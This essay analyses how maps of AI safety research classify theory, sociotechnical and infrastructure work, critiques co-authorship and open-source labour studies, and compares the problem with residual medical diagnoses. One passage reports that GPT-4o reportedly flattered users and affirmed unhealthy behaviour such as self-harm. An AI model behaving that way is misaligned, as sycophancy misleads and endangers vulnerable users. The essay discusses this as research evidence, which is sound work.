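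Wei Dai's list shows that a topic can lack a heading for several reasons. One item, the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking safety seriously, is a matter of strategy, which the Shallow Review excludes. Another, whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy, has no heading, although a post on "wisdom" for aligned AIs appears under agent foundations. The review includes several experiments on a third item, AI manipulation of people.

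At the end of the second post, Wei Dai suggests persuading decision-makers that important problems they cannot see probably exist, whatever those problems are. A policymaker who checks every heading on a map of AI safety and concludes that all the risks are being handled would be making the mistake that worries Wei Dai.

### Do the maps give theory too much room?

A sceptic could find it suspicious that conceptual work does so well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who co-founded MIRI, also started the discussion site LessWrong, whose team built the Alignment Forum. The Shallow Review is published on LessWrong and collects every post about AI from both sites, whereas an academic paper usually has to match its search terms or come from a researcher its compilers already follow.

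The numbers give some support to the sceptic's view. Theory has 12% of the review's headings and 8% of its outputs, but only 2 or 3% of the staff in McAleese's table. The reviewers estimate that the eight theory agendas with staff figures have 14 to 73 FTEs in total. Red-teaming and capability evaluations each have over 100. The review also counts a theorist's blog post as one output, the same as an experiment that took a large team several months.

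McAleese's figure is probably too low, however, because the table consists mainly of organisations and research groups and can miss theorists who work alone on a grant. The forums also help only the theory that people post there, so they don't help a mathematician who proves something useful about learning but never writes "AI alignment".

Like the forum maps, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives theory its own heading. That part of the agenda, *Learning Theory*, covers how training shapes what a model does in new situations, including why a model that did well in training might later act unsafely. This is closer to mainstream machine learning than tiling agents is, so it supports including theory on the map, but not every agenda the forums recognise.

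Maps of conference papers err in the other direction because they exclude forum posts, which make up at least five of the ten outputs under agent foundations. *Whose Safety?*, the November 2026 count described earlier, has no class for theory, so a conceptual conference paper would most likely be grouped with experiments under the safety of highly capable systems. Its totals therefore cannot show whether theory looks larger on the forums than it is.

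The number of headings given to a research area need not be proportional to the number of people working in it. The review has 44 outputs under "Sparse Coding", a single family of methods for finding concepts inside a model, and readers can navigate them because the papers are similar. The theory agendas differ in their mathematics and often in their definition of the problem. If the reviewers had required ten outputs for a heading, only agent foundations, behavior alignment theory and natural abstractions would have kept theirs. The other 35 outputs would have gone into "other theory", raising the section's leftover share from 14% to 54%.

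## Where does sociotechnical research land?

Sociotechnical research studies AI systems together with the people and institutions that use them. Most technical maps have no class for it because their makers rule it out of scope, whereas conceptual research usually gets a small named class.

Sociotechnical research can find problems that testing a model alone will miss. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how readily its model GPT-4o flattered people, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Evaluators typically score a model's replies to prompts. Dai and colleagues (2026) instead analysed users' posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT and found that talk of attachment and emotional dependence had risen sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. Both cases come from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global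 AI Safety Research Priorities*.

A tester can't tell from a single reply whether it will foster dependence, because a message like "I'm here whenever you need me" may comfort one person for an evening and keep another from calling a friend for months. People who write forum posts are not typical users, and a rise in posts doesn't show how many people are dependent or whether the chatbot made them so.

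Other sociotechnical research looks at the company that makes the model. If employees notice worrying behaviour in a new model, the danger depends partly on whether their managers act on the warning or play it down because a release is due, and nobody can learn that by testing the model.

### Out of scope by rule

The 2025 Shallow Review leaves out misuse, policy, standards, and "resilience and indirect risk", though it describes the excluded work as relevant to the overall risk.

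The rule treats two kinds of research in the chatbot example differently, although both concern the same harm. Tests for sycophancy are listed under "Other evals", but a study of how sycophancy affects people over several months would probably count as indirect risk and be left out.

A few headings cover social questions. "Aligned to who?", on people's differing values, has nine outputs. "Aligning what?", on human-AI interactions, institutions that use AI, and economic or cultural systems, has 13. Together they hold 22 of the 772 outputs counted earlier, or about 3%. Two neighbouring headings, on fitting AI into human practices and on deriving its values from a social contract, have eight outputs each and would raise the share to about 5%. But most of these agendas start from what to build into an AI system, and a researcher who interviews nurses about a hospital's new chatbot would not obviously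 belong under any of these headings.

McAleese's table of technical organisations has an "Interdisciplinary" class with two groups, PIBBSS and ACS, which have ten FTEs between them, under 2% of the total. Much more of the work on AI in society is in his non-technical table, which lists the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute under "governance" with 15 FTEs each. Both study AI's effects on the public, but a reader interested only in the technical field would miss them.

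One commenter told McAleese that university programmes on "responsible AI" might also belong in his count, depending on what he meant by AI safety, and suggested that he publish his guidelines for deciding what to include. Without them, readers can't tell whether he left a programme out deliberately or overlooked it.

### Two camps and the people between them

Much research on AI's social effects is called AI ethics, which focuses on fairness, accountability and harms that are already happening. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separately AI ethics and AI safety researchers work. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or security.

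They wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which cut the collection to fewer than 12,000 papers. A language model then judged whether each paper was mainly about either field, leaving 6,442. Roytburg and Miller scored these papers by their keywords:

score = safety matches / (safety matches + ethics matches)

A paper counts as purely safety if it scores 1, purely ethics if it scores 0, and mixed if it scores anything in between. Each author gets a score in the same way, based on all of their papers in the collection. The row below for authors with one paper comes from subtracting the study's figures for authors with two or more from its totals.

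| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with one paper (16,126) | 52.1% | 38.8% | 9.1% |
| Authors with two or more (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Most papers fall into one of two groups and only 9.5% are mixed, but just over half of the authors with more than one paper are mixed. This is partly a result of the scoring, which counts an author as mixed if they have written one paper of each kind or a single mixed paper, regardless of what else they have written. Someone with ten papers picked at random from the collection would have a 1 − 0.905¹⁰ ≈ 63% chance of having at least one mixed paper. Productive authors therefore tend to be scored as mixed, whether or not they set out to connect the fields.

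The score also affects how many papers count as mixed. A paper that matches only one keyword can't be mixed, whatever it is about. If a paper has *n* matches and each is equally likely to come from either list, the chance that it is mixed is

1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

which is 0 for one match, 50% for two and 75% for three. A small mixed class may therefore mean that few papers combine the subjects, or only that abstracts are short. Errors can also push the other way. "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and plain "transparency" is an ethics keyword, so a paper on one subject can easily pick up a match from each list. In a trial on 225 papers of known type, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. Roytburg and Miller added the language model for this reason. It removed irrelevant papers, but the scores of the papers that remained still came from the same keywords.

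"Sociotechnical perspective" is on the ethics list, so a safety researcher who uses the phrase in an abstract moves the paper towards the ethics category, even if it is about how to stop a dangerous system from being released.

### Do the camps work together?

Roytburg and Miller's main result concerns homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linked everyone who had written together, and found that 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same camp. If there were two camps of roughly equal size and people chose co-authors without regard to camp, the share would be about half.

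They checked the result against chance in two ways. First they kept the network and shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. Then they kept the labels and rewired the links at random, leaving each author with as many co-authors as before. They repeated each test 1,000 times, and in both tests the real network was more divided than chance would explain.

The mixed authors seem to be missing from this calculation as a group. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and that the figure for ethics is 68.2%. Suppose that every other collaboration crosses from one camp to the other, and call the number of these x. Then there are 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.77 safety links and 0.682/0.318 ≈ 2.14 ethics links for each crossing, and the share of links within a camp is

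(2.77x + 2.14x) / (2.77x + 2.14x + x) ≈ 0.831

This is exactly the published figure, and it allows for only two groups. Roytburg and Miller must have either dropped the mixed authors at this stage or assigned each to the nearer camp, and they do not explain which. If they dropped them, the 83.1% covers 2,236 authors and excludes 2,328. If they assigned them, many of the collaborations "within" a camp involve people who publish in both. In either case, the figure does not support their claim that four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused" on one field.

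The test is also biased because authors get their labels from the same papers that link them. If five people write two papers together and nothing else, all five get the same label, whatever the papers are about, so all ten links between them count as links within a group. Shuffling labels among individual authors gives such coauthors different labels, which makes the real network look unusually divided by comparison. A fairer test would shuffle the labels among papers and then recompute the authors' labels.

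Roytburg and Miller also asked who connects safety researchers with ethics researchers. For pairs with one researcher from each group, they found the shortest chain of co-authors and counted how many of these chains ran through the authors with the most co-authors.

| Share of chains running through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
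| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 leading authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Roytburg and Miller's abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but their results rank authors, about 228 of them, not papers. The concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. When they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the connecting chains, because a few people in any large co-authorship network know nearly everyone. Their figures don't support their conclusion that the connections collapse faster than chance would predict once the leading authors are removed. Removing 200 authors lowered the top 5%'s share by about 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links.

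The mixed authors are the largest of the three groups, and the chains run through whoever is best connected, so the two fields aren't held together by a small in-between group. Some of the best-connected authors are probably mixed, given how the scoring treats productive authors, but the study doesn't show how many. If a few of these best-connected authors retired, researchers would lose connections within each field as well as between the two.

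Some evidence of a gap remains. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were random. The gap is modest, since only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected at that distance. Co-authorship also misses people who read and cite each other without writing together, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge.

### A fourth pillar in Singapore

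*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of two international conferences, includes more on society without a change in scope. It divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Research on making society more resilient gets one paragraph, at the end of the part on control.

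In the 2026 edition, societal resilience is a fourth part, equal in rank to the others. The stated reason is that incidents of misuse and malfunction had grown and efforts to prevent harm were not enough. The new part covers monitoring the spread and use of AI, responding to incidents, and designing institutions for AI agents, such as ways for agents to build a reputation or make contracts.

The change is smaller than the new heading suggests. Monitoring of the wider AI "ecosystem" already had a subsection in the 2025 section on control, and most of that subsection moved to the new section. Of the 13 numbered subsections in each edition, four dealt mainly with society or institutions in 2025 and five do in 2026. The material on institutions is the clearest addition, since Tegmark and colleagues gave the subject only one sentence.

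Other sociotechnical research is still spread across the document. Studies of AI's effects on jobs, inequality and mental health are under risk assessment, where the 2026 edition calls work on societal impacts "greatly under-emphasized". System safety, which covers a company's procedures and incentives as well as its software, is also under risk assessment. Disagreement among people about how AI should behave is under development, where the 2026 edition adds a warning against "pluralism washing", which means using technical methods for balancing viewpoints in a way that distracts from bias and unequal power. This warning could apply to some of the work under "Aligned to who?".

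Both editions exclude research on AI policy, and both state that technical solutions will not be enough. As evidence, the later edition says that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the previous year's prominent incidents, but market incentives were too weak to make companies do it. It therefore calls for research into why organisations fail to apply safeguards they already have. This question about people and institutions appears in the part on building AI systems.

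### Does it belong in AI safety?

Critics of the technical maps argue that drawing a boundary around the model misdescribes safety. Dobbe (2025) makes this argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, drawing on system safety, a discipline that engineers developed for software in dangerous settings. On this view, safety belongs to the whole system, including the model, its interface, the people who operate it and the organisation whose goals they serve. Safety also differs from reliability, since a model that answers consistently can still be dangerous if a clinic uses it in place of a nurse, and an erratic one may do no harm if someone checks every answer.

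Dobbe was responding to the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by 96 experts. By his account, the report lists bias among its risks, along with harm to jobs, privacy and the environment, although Roytburg and Miller complain that such reports largely neglect bias and fairness. He objects that it then concentrates on technical remedies and never discusses how complete its list of risks is or how they were chosen. A report can thus list a social problem as a risk but leave the research that would address it out of its proposed solutions.

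Others object to the choice of topics. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that researchers who identify the field with catastrophes from future, highly general AI marginalize work on bias, misinformation and economic harm, even though that work plainly aims to prevent harm from AI. Some critics add that attention to speculative disasters diverts money and talent from helping people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument".

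*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common score for classifier accuracy, presents the dispute as one about who should have authority over problems that are partly social. It objects that journalists, companies and researchers turn to an elite of technical developers for answers, and argues that it is "a recipe for disaster" to leave out experts on sociotechnical systems.

The case for these omissions is mostly practical. A list has to stop somewhere, and the Shallow Review already includes more than most people will read. Both it and the Singapore Consensus state openly what they leave out and that it matters. The Shallow Review's title also became more careful, changing from "alignment & safety" in the 2023 edition to "technical AI safety" in later ones.

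There is also a practical argument for excluding this work. According to Roytburg and Miller, engineers find calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" hard to act on because it is seldom clear what to change in a model. A mapmaker could add that the excluded work has its own venues. Two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI supplied 1,349 of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, or 21%.

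Drawing the boundary more generously would also be hard, because people disagree about what counts as sociotechnical. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed papers, favours a broad view of the field but concedes that the idea of "sociotechnical AI safety" needs further investigation. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) defines its subject as the social desirability of AI behaviour. Annotators read the titles and abstracts of 790 papers on language processing and found that 497 were about alignment. Of those, 281 (57%) dealt with text and were sociotechnical by the paper's definition. That is far more than the 3% under the Shallow Review's two headings, but many of the papers are about training models on people's preferences, which the Shallow Review would list as ordinary technical work.

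Dönmez and Falenska's map of sociotechnical research has residual categories of its own. When they sorted the 281 papers by the behaviour each was trying to bring about, the most common label was "underspecified", for abstracts that did not make this clear. This label works like "not otherwise specified" in a medical record. They also grouped subjects with fewer than ten papers each under "other", which is a residual category of the usual kind.

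The practical defence works fairly well against the complaint about topics. A reader who finds no research on bias or labour on a technical map can also consult a map of AI ethics, provided the technical map isn't titled as if it covered the whole field. The defence works less well against Dobbe's argument. If harm comes from how a model, its users and its maker affect one another, two maps that divide these subjects between them may both omit research on how they interact. For example, a study that altered a chatbot's training and then followed its users for a year could be left off the technical map as too social and off the ethics map as too technical. No one seems to have counted how much research of this kind is missing.

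Classifying sociotechnical research under any heading would not settle whether anyone has the authority to stop a release, because a company can ignore a study of its users as easily as a failed test of its model. That authority is a matter of policy, which both editions of the Singapore Consensus leave out.

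## Where do infrastructure and maintenance work land?

Infrastructure work is building and maintaining the tools, datasets, training programmes and workplaces that other research depends on. For example, a researcher who tests a new language model for dishonesty usually relies on questions that other people wrote and software that someone else maintains. The researcher may also have learned the methods on a training programme and may work in an office that a charity runs for people in the field.

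| Kind of work | Example | What researchers get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation software | Inspect Evals | More than 90 ready-made tests of AI models |
| Interpretability library | TransformerLens | Code for looking at a model's internal calculations |
| Dataset | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | People's choices between pairs of chatbot replies |
| Training programme | MATS, in Berkeley | Seminars and supervised research |
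| Shared workplace | Mox, in San Francisco | Desks, events and fellowships |
| Explanation and editing | The former Alignment Newsletter | Summaries of new research |

Mapmakers tend to put training programmes and offices in a residual category and toolmakers under the research that uses the tools. They usually leave out upkeep, because many maps are based on publication counts and fixing a bug doesn't produce a publication.

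### Inside the miscellaneous category

McAleese's largest category of technical organisations, "Misc technical AI safety research", has 220 FTEs. Nearly half are at organisations that mainly train, house or bring together other researchers. McAleese did not divide the category, so the groups below are an interpretation of what each organisation mostly does.

| Main activity | Organisations and FTEs | Total | Share |
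|---|---|---|---|
| Training, workplaces and research sprints | Apart Research 40 and 10, MATS 20, Constellation 18, London Initiative for AI Safety 10 | 98 | 45% |
| Research at companies and non-profits | Google DeepMind 30, FAR 15, Conjecture 10, LawZero 10, GoodAI 5, Center for AI Safety 5, Aligned AI 2 | 77 | 35% |
| Research at universities | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, Future of Humanity Institute 10, Jacob Steinhardt's group 9, Dawn Song 5, Roman Yampolskiy 1 | 45 | 20% |

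Apart Research causes most of the uncertainty. It organises research sprints, short events where teams try out an idea, but also does its own research. It has two rows in McAleese's table, presumably by mistake. The infrastructure group has 88 of 210 FTEs (42%) if the smaller row is removed, or 58 of 180 (32%) if the larger one is. Even if all of Apart's staff were researchers, the other three organisations would make up about a quarter of the category.

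Google DeepMind is in the category because it does several kinds of research and McAleese gave each organisation one label. MATS, whose work is easy to describe, is there because McAleese's scheme has no class for training researchers. MATS is therefore "not elsewhere classified" in the strict sense.

McAleese sorted by research topic, and a shared office doesn't have one. Size can't explain why infrastructure has no class of its own. With 98 FTEs, it would be the third-largest named class, after interpretability (122) and evaluations (100), and with 58 it would be fourth. McAleese named classes far smaller than that.

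People who make software are harder to spot because they are counted in the named classes. Decode Research, which supports the interpretability library SAELens, is listed under "Interpretability" with two FTEs. Britain's AI Security Institute, which created the evaluation software Inspect, is listed under "Evals" with 50. These labels are reasonable, but a reader who takes the FTE figures as counts of people running experiments will overestimate their number.

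Some infrastructure organisations have no row in either of McAleese's tables, including BlueDot, which runs online courses on AI safety, and Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and a Berkeley event venue called Lighthaven. McAleese said he included the organisations he could find that focused on safety research or on non-technical work such as governance, so it is unclear whether he excluded these two or didn't find them.

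### Rules that count papers and skip tools

Arb Research, which compiles the Shallow Review, openly excludes code repositories, where programmers store and update software online, so a missing tool may have been left out on purpose. A tool can still get in through a paper about it. One agenda on the 2025 list is to build open tools that explain AI systems, to "level up the whole field". But the entries record what people wrote about their tools, and a reader can't tell from them whether the tools still work.

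Suppose an engineer spends three months building a library, publishes a paper on it, and spends the next 21 months repairing it as new models come out. On a map of outputs, the engineer has one entry for the first year and none for the second. A colleague who used the library for four papers has four entries. The map is accurate about papers, but someone using it to judge who was busy in the second year would wrongly conclude that the engineer was not.

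The rule would exclude part of Arb Research's own project. Anyone mapping the field by that rule would list the 2025 review post but not its repository of data and code, or the website that Ozzie Gooen and the organisation QURI built for it.

The maintainers of Inspect Evals got round the problem by writing a paper about maintenance. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes their first eight months of looking after the collection, which the AI Security Institute, the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute set up together. It presents the lessons as methods, including a system for managing groups of volunteers and statistics for deciding how often to repeat a test. Tripp-Reimer did something similar for nurses by getting "culture brokerage" into the research literature first. The approach is limited because a paper needs something new, which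 another eight months of the same repairs might not provide.

A mapmaker can also exclude datasets without mentioning it in the main text. When Roytburg and Miller used a language model to choose papers on AI safety and ethics, they gave it instructions, printed in their appendix, to reject any paper "about a dataset or survey without a novel contribution in ethics or safety", as well as traditional software engineering that wasn't specific to AI. A new dataset for measuring gender bias would probably pass, because the measurement is a contribution, but a corrected edition of an old dataset probably wouldn't, even if much of the field relied on it.

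The published figures don't show how many papers this rule removed. The language model cut the set from 11,831 papers to 6,442, but Roytburg and Miller don't give a count for each reason. About three quarters of the rejected papers came from language processing conferences, which publish many dataset papers, and that might explain part of the loss. However, the safety keywords used to select papers for this stage included "testing" and "validation", which could match a paper on almost anything.

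Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of the model's decisions by hand and agreed with more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that the model followed its instructions, but it can't show whether those instructions were suited to mapping the field. They were reasonable for a study of co-authorship. Someone who reused the 6,442 papers to estimate how much work goes into safety datasets would underestimate it.

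### What studies of open-source software have measured

The safety tools named so far are mostly open-source software, which anyone may read, change and share. Research on open source therefore comes closest to measuring how visible this work is.

Meluso, Casari and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, reported that about half of open-source work is invisible. They recruited 142 people through Twitter between January and June 2022. To avoid attracting only people who already had views on "invisible labor", they advertised a survey about receiving credit. Participants considered all their work on shared projects over two years, including work other than coding, and rated from 1 to 5 how often they got credit and how often their tasks were known to two or more people, to one other person, or to nobody else.

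On average, participants rated how often they got credit for tasks at 2.96 and for projects at 3.07. If 1 means 0% and 5 means 100%, these convert to

(2.96 − 1) / 4 ≈ 49% and (3.07 − 1) / 4 ≈ 52%

Meluso and colleagues give a combined figure of 50.1%, which seems to come from a conversion of this kind. In their results it is the share of work that receives credit, but in the abstract it is the share that is "uncompensated". The slip hardly changes the number, but "uncompensated" is misleading because the survey asked about credit, not pay. "About half" also depends on the scale, since somebody who ticked the middle box out of uncertainty counts as having received credit for exactly half of their tasks.

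Their other main result, that two in three tasks are invisible, is weaker. They averaged the answers to the three questions about who knew, compared the averages, and counted a task as invisible if at most one other person knew about it. Two of the three questions therefore measure invisible work. A participant who gave the same answer, say 3, to all of them would produce

(3 + 3) / (3 + 3 + 3) = 2/3

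which is the published result. This doesn't prove that the participants answered carelessly, but a survey in which everyone had shrugged would have found the same thing. The definition is also strict. If a task counted as visible once a single colleague knew about it, the invisible share would be under a third.

The experiment inside the survey is more convincing. Half of the participants, chosen at random, first answered the question about work nobody else knew of, and the others started with work that two or more people knew of. The first group then rated credit as about 30% more important, give or take 20 percentage points. Meluso and colleagues suggest that the word "open" may have the opposite effect and lead contributors to assume that others can see their work. Contributors can publish all their code without leaving any record of the time they spent answering users' questions.

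Only 19% of participants were dissatisfied with how often they got credit, and one wrote that people who want recognition are "the problem with open source". Others complained about what the software platforms counted. One pointed out that someone who spent hours writing a bug report could get no more credit than someone who left a short comment on it. Another thought that reviewing other people's code was harder than writing new code and deserved more credit.

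For *Invisible Labor*, Lange, Gibson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 open-source contributors, many of them project leaders, and sorted their answers into four types of invisible labour from earlier workplace research.

| Type | Example from the interviews | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Team work | Sharing personal news and photographs | 4 |
| Physical care work | Helping people with their code | 6 |
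| Emotional labour | Telling newcomers that it is fine to be wrong | 7 |
| Administrative work | Arranging visas and refunds for a workshop | 5 |

Twelve of the 19 appear in at least one row. The numbers are rough, since the person quoted on visas is not among the five counted for administrative work. "Physical care work" originally meant looking after the office, such as cleaning up after a party. Online projects have no office, and the researchers apparently stretched the class to cover help with programming. They also treated everything except code contributions as invisible, so their table can't show what share of the work goes unseen.

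The interviews are more useful for understanding why upkeep gets neglected. Leaders can't order volunteers to do dull jobs, and newcomers prefer to add features they need or that others will notice. One leader compared maintenance to taking out the trash. Another said the project had perhaps too many contributors and too few people to maintain and review what they wrote. In academic projects, testing and release work suffered because it didn't help anybody finish a PhD. AI safety tools written by students and short-term fellows could easily have the same problem.

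Lange and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which 57% of open-source projects had a "truck factor" of one, meaning that losing one person would be enough to derail them. Their own sample came from lists of grant-winning projects. They wrote to 274 contributors and got 31 replies, so they probably heard from unusually committed people at unusually secure projects.

### The people who make the data

Data work means collecting, writing, labelling and checking the examples that developers use to train or test a model. It matters to AI safety because a common way to make a chatbot safer is to train it on people's judgements of its replies. If those people are rushed or misunderstand the instructions, the chatbot learns their mistakes.

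Arb Research's review covers this subject in a section called "Better data", which was new in 2025. The section lists 24 outputs under five headings, about 3% of the 772 listed outside the company section. They cover methods, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data or detecting examples that an attacker has planted. Five of the outputs concern the quality of data from people, and eight concern data that AI systems generate, partly to get round the shortage of human feedback. The review leaves out the people who do the rating, and a list of research agendas could hardly do otherwise, but the reason given in the review for studying the quality of such data is that alignment depends on it.

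Lange and colleagues wrote in 2025 that technology companies advertise the power of AI while relying on large numbers of badly paid "ghost workers", a term from a 2019 book by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri. Meluso and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Toxtli and colleagues used a browser add-on to track people doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers spent nearly a third of their time on invisible tasks. If that time was unpaid, a worker who earned $6 for each hour of listed tasks earned about $4 an hour overall.

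This is better evidence than the open-source survey in one respect, because the add-on recorded what people did instead of relying on their memories. But it covered all kinds of online piecework, and workers whom a contractor pays by the hour to rate chatbot replies may lose less time, or lose it in other ways.

The people who design a dataset are much better placed to get credit than its raters, because they can publish a paper that other researchers will cite. A map of outputs may then list the dataset once, under the designers' names. That entry covers thousands of hours of rating but doesn't show how much rating was done.

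### Paid for from another budget

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no problem, arguing that research maps leave out infrastructure because funders pay for it from separate budgets for "field-building", the effort to bring people into a field and help them work there. On this view, MATS doesn't need to appear on a map of research agendas if it is funded from one of those budgets.

For training programmes, the objection is largely right. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* is an open call for proposals from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety. It lists four kinds of project: training and mentorship, events, groups, and resources such as newsletters and videos. Past grantees include MATS and BlueDot. The call mostly excludes technical research, so a research map that omits training programmes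 separates the two much as the funder's budget does.

The call also has a fifth heading, "Other", which covers discussion platforms, career advice, and co-working and event spaces. Shared offices are in a residual category on both the funder's list and McAleese's. This does little obvious harm on a funder's list, because Coefficient Giving mentions such spaces by name and invites almost any project that builds capacity, so an office manager who reads the page will know to apply.

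The objection applies less well to research software. Researchers can't do some of their experiments without a library such as TransformerLens, but it isn't quite research, nor is it a course, an event, a group or a newsletter. Coefficient Giving concedes that the line "can be fuzzy" and has other programmes that might pay for such tools, but a maintainer still has to work out which one to ask.

Some maintainers have sought funding on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. Some of these donors are "regrantors", who distribute a budget that Manifund gives them. In Manifund's *Inspect Evals* (2025), the maintainers of Inspect Evals asked for money to support their work. They said they bring volunteers' tests up to a common standard and adjust them when users report problems. Without a shared collection, they argued, researchers would have to run unmaintained code from many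 separate projects.

One regrantor's record on Manifund shows gifts of $19,703 to Inspect Evals, $13,000 to TransformerLens and $6,800 to SAELens and related projects. Another regrantor there gave Inspect Evals $10,000. These tools had some support, but the sums were small. A programmer who contributes to Inspect asked for $10,000 to cover one month of full-time work. At that rate, the two gifts to Inspect Evals would pay one person for about three months, and the gift to TransformerLens would pay for less than six weeks. The projects may well have had other income, and the British government funds the institute that created Inspect.

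The same programmer's report, Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, shows how such work disappears from the record. The programmer reports writing documentation and investigating bugs with no accepted code changes to show for it, so a count of accepted changes would miss this work. A company called Meridian Labs also based parts of two software packages on the programmer's earlier work, and someone who looked only at the finished packages might credit that work to Meridian.

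TransformerLens did better. In Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, its maintainer Bryce Meyer later reported that full-time development was funded to the end of the year. The test release of version 3 could in principle handle nearly 5,000 models, compared with about 200 for version 2. Meyer then had to step back, and a contributor who had joined the previous autumn took over as primary maintainer in February 2026, according to TransformerLens's announcement of version 3.0. The project survived because someone else already knew the code, and money alone could not have arranged that at short notice.

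Donors can also support things that don't fit their categories. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the regrantors, had set money aside for individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their users. He gave $25,000, about half of what remained, to Lightcone, and wrote on Manifund that its venue was "not in the category of things I wanted to fund" but deserved support. Another donor gave $50,000, partly because they believed Lightcone had more trouble than most getting money from the usual funders. These comments come only from people who gave, so they are weak evidence about donors who kept to their categories.

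Shared offices also have to appeal for money. In March 2026, Mox set out to raise $450,000 and thought it could use up to $1.2 million, according to Manifund (2026). These figures show how much Mox wanted, which may be more than it needed, and it had already been running for a year.

Keeping a tool going may be harder to fund than starting one. *Funding Opportunities 2025* (2025), from the team behind the general data-cleaning program OpenRefine, reports that a single grant now rarely covers a full year of the project's costs. After talking to funders and other projects, the team concluded that money had moved towards AI and "breakthroughs" and away from maintenance. AI safety tools may benefit from the move towards AI, but a maintainer who wants a year's pay to keep an existing library working has no breakthrough to offer, whatever the library is for.

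## Does work without a category of its own get less support?

Shared offices and research software often lack both a heading of their own and secure money. The nursing case suggests how the missing heading could cause the insecure funding, since work without a code leaves no record to defend in a budget. A simpler explanation is that mapmakers rarely name small projects and funders give them small sums. Weak work may also be both left off the map and poorly funded. If size and quality explain the pattern, adding a heading will not bring the work more support.

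Funding can also affect which categories exist. The Iowa nurses needed published studies to add a treatment to their list, and someone had to fund those studies first.

One way to separate these explanations is to find something that has no category but is neither small nor weak, and see whether people neglect it anyway. A better way is to compare support before and after somebody creates a category, using a similar case that stayed unnamed as a check. Suppose that two neglected illnesses each attract four studies a year. A committee names one of them, and five years later it attracts 12 a year while the other attracts nine. The name can then take credit for

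(12 − 4) − (9 − 4) = 3

extra studies a year, since the other five would probably have come anyway. Even three may be too many if the committee picked that illness because researchers were already getting interested in it.

### A residual diagnosis with most of the patients

Eating disorders nearly provide the first kind of evidence. DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, named only anorexia nervosa, in which people keep their weight dangerously low, and bulimia nervosa, in which they binge and then try to undo it, for example by vomiting. Doctors recorded any other serious eating disorder as "eating disorder not otherwise specified" (EDNOS). Despite the label, most of these patients were "not elsewhere classified" in the stricter sense, because their doctors knew plenty about them but the manual had no class for them.

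Fairburn and Bohn (2005), in *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)*, combined four samples totalling 675 adult outpatients. Of these, 60.0% had EDNOS, 25.5% had bulimia and 14.5% had anorexia. Yet nobody had studied how to treat EDNOS, except in a small subgroup with "binge eating disorder", who binge but don't use extreme methods to control their weight. Anorexia had a large literature despite being the rarest of the three diagnoses in these clinics, so the number of patients can't explain the neglect of EDNOS.

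EDNOS does not seem to have been a mild condition either. In *The severity and status of eating disorder NOS*, Fairburn, Cooper and colleagues (2007) assessed 170 consecutive patients at clinics in Oxford and Leicester, and 102 of them, again 60%, had EDNOS. The patients with EDNOS had been ill for more than eight years on average. Those with bulimia worried slightly more about their shape and weight and drank more alcohol, but otherwise the two groups looked much the same. The comparison with anorexia is weaker, because only eight patients had it and the study left out people who were extremely underweight.

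The rival explanation therefore fails in its simplest form, but that doesn't prove that the label reduced support. Fairburn and Bohn suggested that the label might be partly responsible, but on research money they offered only an "impression" that grant-giving bodies did not treat such diagnoses as a priority. They did not count applications or refusals. Their evidence about care is more direct. Some countries restricted treatment or reimbursement for patients with a "not otherwise specified" diagnosis, so the category itself could limit a patient's access to care.

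Researchers may also have avoided EDNOS because it was hard to study. Doctors diagnosed it by exclusion, with no list of required features, so two clinics could use the label for quite different people, and researchers planning a trial had no agreed rule for whom to admit. Binge eating disorder officially belonged to EDNOS and accounted for less than 10% of patients in the samples that reported it. But DSM-IV included provisional criteria for it, for use in research, and it was the only part of EDNOS with treatment studies. Researchers apparently needed only a usable definition, not an official category, though their interest may have come first and led to the definition.

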